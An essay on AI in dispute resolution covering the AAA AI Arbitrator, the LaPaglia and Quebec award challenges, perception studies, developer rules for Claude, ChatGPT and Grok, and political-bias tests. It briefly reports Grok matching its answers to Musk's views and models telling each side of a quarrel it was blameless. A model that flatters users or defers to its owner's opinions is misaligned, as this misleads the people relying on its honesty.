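The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, developers trained it on AAA construction awards and refined it with help from human experts. The steps below come from the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since February, and its web page *AI Arbitrator*.

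1. The party bringing the claim agrees to the process, files an outline of the dispute and pays $2,500.
2. The other party has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the fee back. If the parties' contract already provides for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary process.
3. The parties take turns submitting written arguments and evidence, usually with ten business days for each submission.
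4. The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct any mistakes. It then produces a summary of the whole case with a timeline, and the parties can comment on this for the human arbitrator to read.
5. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. She must disclose anything that might reasonably raise doubts about her impartiality. If a party objects to her on grounds such as bias, the AAA replaces her.
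6. The AI sets out the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and analyses them. After she has given any feedback, it drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs and issues the award. It is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Afterwards the parties can ask her to correct clerical errors and miscalculations, but she cannot reconsider her decision.

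The fourth step lets the parties correct the AI before anyone rules, for example if it misreads a builder's claim about a late delivery. Ana had no such chance when Ben called Grok into their argument. Doreen would also have benefited from a chance to correct the mediator's summary of her story.

The process would suit few everyday quarrels. The couple with the wet carpet would have to pay $2,500 to file a counterclaim for $500. Their case also depends on whether they or the cleaner told the truth about the door, and an arbitrator who reads only documents cannot question either side.

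### A draft that the parties never see

Both sides consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision" when they choose the process. Elsewhere the AAA stresses that the tool does not decide cases and that the human arbitrator is responsible for the award. These descriptions are compatible only if the arbitrator is willing to overturn the AI's draft.

The human arbitrator has some reasons to accept the AI's draft award as written. The draft comes with reasons and looks finished, the deadline is short, and the process saves money partly because she does less of the work. Professional arbitrators in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment changed their decisions when they learned who had appointed them, so a complete draft award could plausibly influence them too. No published experiment appears to have compared the decisions of the AAA's arbitrators with and without a draft.

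The parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor its draft, so the losing side can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. But showing them the draft could create a new grievance. Suppose the draft awarded a builder $40,000 and the arbitrator cut this to $10,000. A builder who saw both figures would feel that the arbitrator had taken away $30,000, even if the draft contained an obvious mistake. The AAA could avoid this by publishing how often its arbitrators reverse or substantially change a draft, without revealing drafts in individual cases.

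A system trained on past awards may also repeat any bias the arbitrators had. In the securities cases, the whole pool of arbitrators leaned towards the industry. There is no evidence of a similar bias in AAA construction awards, but a homeowner in dispute with a builder would have good reason to ask whether there is one.

### Few parties willing to go first

*The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a May review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not produced an award as of March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (Simson, 2026) found lawyers interested but reluctant to be the first to try it. Someone just accused of breaking a contract may also distrust any procedure the accuser suggests.

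The AAA advertises that cases using the tool finish 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. It published the same figures in October 2025, before the tool was available, and attributed them to early testing, so they provide little evidence about real disputes.

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) extended the technology to a Resolution Simulator, which one party can use alone before filing a construction case. It applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to that party's submissions and predicts a decision, to help the party plan its legal or negotiating strategy. The AAA also hopes that trying the simulator will make people more willing to use the AI Arbitrator.

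The simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, which could weaken the arbitrator's claim to be neutral. A builder could test several versions of an argument on the simulator, find the one that does best, and then propose the AI Arbitrator to a homeowner who has never used either tool. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* emphasises that the two tools are separate, but they are separate only in purpose, since one serves both parties and the other helps one of them plan. The AAA could require parties to disclose any use of the simulator, or give both sides equal access to it before they consent to the AI Arbitrator.

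The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a press release about a survey, reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it much more than those who don't. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to use it. The professionals surveyed also choose and run arbitrations for a living, so the survey doesn't show how a party feels after losing one.

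### LaPaglia v Valve

An arbitrator can also use AI without the parties' agreement. John LaPaglia, a gamer, lost a competition claim against Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, in an award issued by an AAA arbitrator in January 2025. *5 Takeaways from LaPaglia v. Valve* (Shmatenko, 2025) reports that LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had relied heavily on ChatGPT or a similar tool to write it. The case did not involve the AI Arbitrator, which did not yet exist.

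According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia said the arbitrator had told the parties that he used AI to write articles. LaPaglia also said the arbitrator wanted to decide quickly because of an upcoming trip to the Galápagos Islands. Neither remark proves that ChatGPT wrote any of the award. LaPaglia also complained that the arbitrator had combined claims without consent.

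In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that the dispute raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) notes that the judge did not address the allegations about AI. The award therefore stood without a ruling on whether the arbitrator had used ChatGPT or was allowed to.

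Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes an April ruling in which the Quebec Superior Court set aside an award in a dispute involving Santé Québec, the province's health agency. An AI tool had invented every legal citation in the arbitrator's analysis. The court accepted that arbitrators may use AI for assistance but not to make the decision for them. An American court might have let the award stand. David Horton, a law professor interviewed by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to set aside an award, because American courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

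The fake citations made the Quebec case unusually easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI if the award contained no such errors. As AI tools make fewer obvious mistakes, a losing party will have less evidence of secret use but just as much reason to suspect it. If an arbitrator discloses at the start what she will use AI for, the parties can object before they know who has won.

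### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

Experiments on imagined cases suggest that many people start out preferring a human judge. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, reports experiments with 1,822 participants. They recognised that an algorithm would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to bring a case to one. They trusted the algorithm least in cases with complicated emotions, which would include most quarrels between couples, so a construction dispute about invoices is a better place to start using AI arbitrators.

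In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested whether a hearing and an easily understood decision might narrow the gap. They asked people to rate the fairness of proceedings before human and AI judges, with and without these features. People rated the human judge as fairer overall, but both features improved the AI judge's ratings, and in some comparisons an AI judge with them was rated as fair as a human judge without them. Doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than any feeling that it couldn't listen or show respect.

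People do not always prefer human decision-makers. Theo Araujo and colleagues surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands, who often rated decisions by AI as highly as decisions by human experts, or higher, even though many had general worries about automated decisions. Such ratings probably depend on the kind of decision and on which human the respondent has in mind, since someone who expects a biased official may welcome a decision by AI.

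These experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and people who now use AI every day may answer differently. None of the participants had lost a real case. They were also comparing AI judges with human ones, whereas a party offered the AAA's system must decide whether it trusts an AI and a human working together. That party might think the human will catch the AI's mistakes, or it might suspect that the human only signs what the AI has written.

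### What both sides gain by agreeing first

When both sides have agreed to an AI arbitrator, neither can complain that AI was brought in secretly, a complaint that was central to LaPaglia's case. Consent is most meaningful when a party can refuse with little harm to itself. A party whose contract provides for AAA arbitration can turn down the AI Arbitrator before any arbitrator has seen the case, and it still gets an ordinary arbitration. Keeneye, by contrast, had to decide whether to object to its arbitrators while they were still deciding its case.

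That protection would be weaker if companies obtained consent in advance through standard contracts. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases eventually, according to Bloomberg Government. A customer who clicked through a contract years earlier has legally agreed, but may not learn until a dispute begins that an AI will draft the ruling. The AAA could require new consent from consumers and employees after a dispute arises, but fewer cases would then use the system.

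A hearing for both sides makes errors easier to catch, and research on procedural justice suggests that it also makes losing easier to accept. But in the AAA's process, the parties mostly write to a machine and correct its summaries. They may feel heard, especially if the award refers to their corrections, or they may feel that they have only been checking a computer's work. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that people would feel heard, but the cases were imagined.

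When a system's role is fixed, the parties know what to reveal to it. If it will draft the ruling, they can leave settlement offers out of the file. Under the AAA's rules, the parties can pause the arbitration for up to 30 days to negotiate or go to mediation, so they don't have to bargain in front of the system that will draft the award. An AI mediator that could later switch to deciding the case would have the same problem as a human in med-arb. The problem might be worse with an AI, because the parties couldn't know whether it had discarded what they told it in confidence.

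Nobody has published a study of what happens when the same parties use an AI mediator or arbitrator repeatedly. A construction company with thirty disputes a year could learn which arguments work best with the AI, while a homeowner would use it only once. Repeated use might also increase trust if each side won some cases.

The largest gap in the evidence is whether losing parties accept awards drafted by AI. The AAA could record how often losers pay without the winner going to court, and compare cases that used the AI Arbitrator with similar ones that didn't. Its rules also let the parties agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, so the loser can reject it, as litigants could in the federal arbitrations that Lind and colleagues studied. The AAA could randomly assign willing parties to an advisory award drafted by AI or one written entirely by a human, then compare how often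 losers reject each kind.

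## Rules that AI developers set for assistants in disputes

The AAA wrote its rules for a system with one job. General-purpose assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Grok have no fixed role in a dispute, so their behaviour depends partly on general instructions from their developers. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude, OpenAI has published the Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT, and xAI publishes the prompts it gives Grok.

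*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly asks Claude to use good judgement and explains why, while accepting that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. OpenAI relies more on rules. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still sees these as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character.

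The choice between rules and judgement affects an assistant's standing, because a person whose opponent has called it in can check whether it followed a published rule but has little way to check its judgement. Rules also have limits. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases, and a quarrel in which both people have a point is a difficult case.

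Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Both companies tell their models not to flatter users, yet in tests, models from both have found each side of the same quarrel not at fault.

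### Whom the assistant works for

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for those Claude acts for: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and the users who talk to it. Claude generally trusts them in that order. It should still care about the wellbeing of other people in a conversation, but it doesn't take instructions from them. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

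These rules are sensible for an adviser to one side, but they are harder to apply in a group chat, because Anthropic defines users by their role in the conversation. If a household shares one assistant, two quarrelling flatmates may both be users with an equal claim on it. If one of them has connected her own assistant to the chat, the other may be a non-principal. He might see the same name and the same kind of message in both cases, and not know whether he is a user.

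The difference also affects how the assistant treats his words. When a user pastes in somebody else's message, Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. So if she forwards his text saying "tell her to drop it", Claude doesn't have to obey. But if he types the same words as a user in a shared chat, he is giving an instruction that conflicts with hers. Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment where roles are unclear, and says it will probably publish more guidance for complicated settings.

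Another problem is that an assistant's operator may have ties to one side of a dispute. If a letting agency offers tenants an assistant built on Claude, the agency is the operator, so its instructions usually carry more weight than a tenant's, and the tenant may not be able to see them. The agency can't override some protections for users, but it could limit which subjects the assistant discusses. A tenant who asked the assistant about a dispute with the landlord would be consulting a third party with an undisclosed tie to the other side. Halliburton was in a similar position when it didn't know about its arbitrator's later work for Chubb.

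OpenAI has a similar chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The value of care gives people outside the chain some protection, since it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social norms. One of the three goals in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", though losing an argument in front of friends is not usually serious harm.

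When OpenAI introduced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, it said the assistant would follow the conversation and decide when to reply and when to stay quiet, and that anyone could call on it by name. It also said ChatGPT would not use people's personal memories there, which is an important safeguard in a quarrel. Mowshowitz describes new guidance telling the model to use what it knows from past chats, where possible without drawing attention to it, and not to give away private information. That may help in a private chat, but if an assistant brought one flatmate's months of complaints into a shared conversation, the other flatmate would be answering accusations he could not see.

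Grok's prompts are much shorter than either document, and xAI can change them quickly. The company, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, publishes prompts there for its chat assistant and for the bot that people tag on X. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described one change in July 2025. When people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it had been searching for what xAI or Elon Musk had said to match its answer to theirs, so xAI added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's own "independent analysis".

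| | Claude (constitution of January 2026) | ChatGPT (Model Spec of October 2026) | Grok (prompt change of July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Anthropic, operators and users, usually in that order | Users, within limits set by OpenAI and by developers | In practice, whoever tags it |
| What it owes people who did not call it | Honesty and consideration, but not representation | Attention to their circumstances and to social norms | The new line does not mention them |
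| When it gives an opinion | Seldom on divisive political and moral questions | When someone asks it to take a side; otherwise it should be objective | When asked, based on its own analysis |
| How it treats settled facts | It should state them plainly, even if they are unwelcome | It should be truthful about what it knows and how certain it is | It should reach them independently of its owner's views |

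### Opinions and settled facts

Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant because Claude serves people on all sides of deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and not volunteer its own opinion. If someone asks directly, it may decline to share its view while admitting that it has one. This reticence applies to questions on which reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. When the evidence is clear, Claude should not present false balance.

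Claude's constitution compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, a comparison that fits political discussion better than a private quarrel. People in those roles do not work for one member of the public against another, but Claude often does, because the constitution also tells it to act for its users. Someone who has read only the passage about judges and mediators might expect more neutrality than a user's private assistant owes them.

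OpenAI's rule has a different weakness, which appears in group chats. According to Constantin, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and users and developers can change most defaults. This causes little trouble in a private chat, because the person who asks for a partisan answer knows that it is one. In a group chat, however, one person can request a partisan answer against another. The rule would be safer there if the assistant took a side only when everyone in the dispute had asked it to, or clearly labelled the answer as a case for one of them.

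The companies broadly agree that a model should not hide the truth to please somebody, but in a personal dispute, usually nobody has established the facts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. "He owes me the deposit" is an unsupported premise when an assistant has heard it from only one person. It may well be true, but the assistant would be wrong to treat it as settled.

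Mowshowitz quotes a passage on the related problem of what the user really wants. The model can point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. In a quarrel, an assistant can follow this rule by asking whether somebody wants to send an accusation to the whole group. If they do, the assistant still has to be honest with the people who will read the accusation.

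### What the tests of political balance measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested how evenly their models handle politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Its researchers used about 500 prompts on 100 topics and framed each topic in five ways, from neutral to emotionally charged in either political direction. Another model scored the answers for five faults:

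- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- escalating the user's charged language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, a directory entry on the test, reports that the models were nearly objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts but moderately biased on charged ones. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than their predecessors, but people in a quarrel tend to write charged prompts, on which the models did worst.

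OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses in real use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure would be low even for a fairly biased model. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 5.75 per cent of those in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, OpenAI's estimate would still mean that fewer than about 1 in 500 political responses showed bias.

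In a test published in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides, such as one to explain why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better and one to do the same for the Republican approach. The test used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the model helped both sides equally well, whether it refused, and whether its answers acknowledged opposing views.

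| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The judge was one of the models under test, but it rated two competitors above itself, so it doesn't seem to have strongly favoured its own company. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. Unlike the first judge, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

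A high score does not mean that people will see a model as balanced. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted, so perceptions depend at least partly on what a model writes. But although Grok 4 came second in Anthropic's test, Americans still split along party lines when researchers attached Grok's name to fact-checks. Both results can be correct, because the fact-checks came from the bot on X and the test used different tasks.

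The paired test compares answers to two separate users, each of whom would normally see only one answer, so it does not measure fairness in a quarrel. By this standard, an assistant is even-handed if it writes an equally persuasive speech for each side, or if it tells a mother and her daughter, in separate chats, that neither did anything wrong. In a group chat, two opponents read the same answer, and each judges it by how it affects their own case. Neither company has published a score for that situation.

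The tests also don't cover who asked. People rarely ask Claude whom to vote for (about 0.01 per cent of American conversations, by Anthropic's estimate) and more often ask where a candidate stands. A test of political information is reasonably close to that second use, but it is much less informative about how an assistant treats a user who wants it to tell a particular person that he is wrong.

### What staying out costs

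Psychologists have found that people often resent neutrality and may not believe it. So a company that has its assistant stay out of every dispute may not avoid these problems, even though nobody could then complain that the assistant had ruled for the other side.

In *Whoever Is Not with Me Is against Me* (2017), Alex Shaw, Peter DeScioli and colleagues asked people to judge friends who took a side, or refused to, when someone they knew was in a conflict. Staying neutral could damage the friendship, particularly when the friend was close enough that the person had expected support. People expected less from more distant acquaintances and had less reason to feel let down by them.

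An assistant could meet both reactions in one conversation. A woman who has confided in it for months may feel betrayed if it won't back her up, while her flatmate, who has never used it, may be relieved. The assistant would then lose the most standing with the person who brought it into the dispute. That gives its developer a commercial reason to favour that person, who is also the customer. The comparison with friendship is speculative, however, and Shaw's participants were not judging machines.

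Ike Silver and Alex Shaw (2022) examined a different drawback of neutrality in *When and Why "Staying Out of It" Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements*. In a series of experiments, including imagined situations and choices of partner with money at stake, people often distrusted someone who declined to take a side, suspecting that the person was hiding an opinion to avoid the consequences. In some comparisons, they trusted that person no more than someone who openly disagreed with them. Declining damaged trust less when the person seemed to have no such motive for hiding an opinion.

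This finding poses a problem for Anthropic's rule that Claude may decline to share a view while admitting it has one. Admitting a view is honest, and falsely denying one would be worse, but the admission also confirms people's suspicion that those who stay out of a dispute are hiding an opinion. Companies also have an obvious motive for avoiding controversy, so users have reason to doubt that an assistant's silence is principled. However, the experiments studied how people judge other people, mostly on moral or political issues, and users who think of an assistant as a tool might not suspect it of hiding anything.

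The reason an assistant gives for staying out of a dispute probably matters. "I don't take sides" sounds like a policy for protecting the company. If the assistant instead says "I've only heard from one of you," both people can see that this is true and can do something about it. Giving this reason also commits the assistant to listening once the other person replies.

Developers do not treat refusal as automatically safe. OpenAI's political test counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias, and Askell and colleagues write that being unhelpful is never "trivially 'safe'" from Anthropic's point of view. Refusal can also favour one side of a dispute over money, because whoever already has the money keeps it.

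### "Tell him he owes me the deposit"

Suppose Nina rented a room from Omar, the main tenant of a flat, and paid him a £400 deposit. She moved out a month ago, and he hasn't returned the deposit. In the household's group chat, she tags an AI assistant and writes, "Tell him he owes me the deposit." The assistant does not know that Omar thinks she burned the kitchen worktop.

The assistant could give a verdict: "Omar, you owe Nina the £400. She paid it and she has moved out, so you need to return it." Nina gets what she asked for, and if there was no damage, the answer is right and may save a week of argument. But a third party Omar did not choose has ruled against him in front of his flatmates before he has said anything. If he then posts a photograph of the worktop, the assistant has to either retreat or defend a ruling it made without the evidence, and Nina can screenshot the first answer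 in both cases.

The assistant could refuse by saying, "I can't take sides in a personal dispute. It would be best for the two of you to talk about this." This would avoid wrongly accusing Omar. He would have nothing to object to, and the assistant could still help later. But Nina and Omar are already talking, and he still has the £400. Nina may conclude that the assistant agrees with her but won't say so, or that it agrees with Omar. If he has no reason for keeping the money, the refusal has protected him from hearing a simple point that any sensible friend would have made.

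The assistant could instead give the rule and the facts it depends on: "A deposit normally goes back to the person who paid it, minus any unpaid rent and the cost of damage beyond ordinary wear. So it depends on whether Nina owed rent or damaged anything, and on what you agreed. The law where you live may add deadlines." Both of them can check this, and it doesn't decide against either of them. It also helps Nina, because Omar now has to give a reason for keeping her money, though the assistant may have supplied him with reasons he didn't have before. Deposit rules also vary from place to place, so a general statement can mislead. And Nina asked for a simple message, so a full paragraph may look like a defence of Omar.

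Finally, the assistant could ask the other person: "Omar, Nina says you owe her the deposit. I've only heard her side. How do you see it?" Omar gets to give his side before anyone judges him, which people value even when they lose. The assistant also attributes the claim to Nina rather than making it itself. But Omar still has to answer a charge, which Cobb and Rifkin identified as the second speaker's disadvantage, and he may not want a machine to question him in front of his friends. If he ignores the question, the assistant should not treat his silence as an admission. Nina may also feel that she asked for help and the assistant only asked questions.

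The assistant could keep most of the benefits by stating the rule and then asking each of them a question: "A deposit normally goes back to the person who paid it, minus unpaid rent and damage beyond ordinary wear. Omar, do you think anything should come off it? Nina, did the two of you agree anything in writing?" Asking both of them makes Omar look less like a defendant. If he says nothing should come off, the assistant can tell him plainly that he should return the £400. If he mentions the worktop, Nina can reply, and they will be arguing about how much a burn costs to repair.

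The right answer also depends on whose assistant it is. If it belongs to the household, it should not speak for Nina alone. If it is Nina's, it can properly help her, and the most useful reply may be a message for her to send in her own name: "Hi Omar, could you please return my £400 deposit by Friday? If you think anything should be deducted, let me know what and why." Omar would then know he was hearing from Nina and could argue with her.

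Nobody appears to have tested these replies on real flatmates. Researchers could randomly assign the replies in staged disputes over small sums, then ask both people how fair the assistant was and whether they would let it help again. They would need to report each side's answers separately, because an average could hide a reply that pleased Nina but lost Omar's trust.
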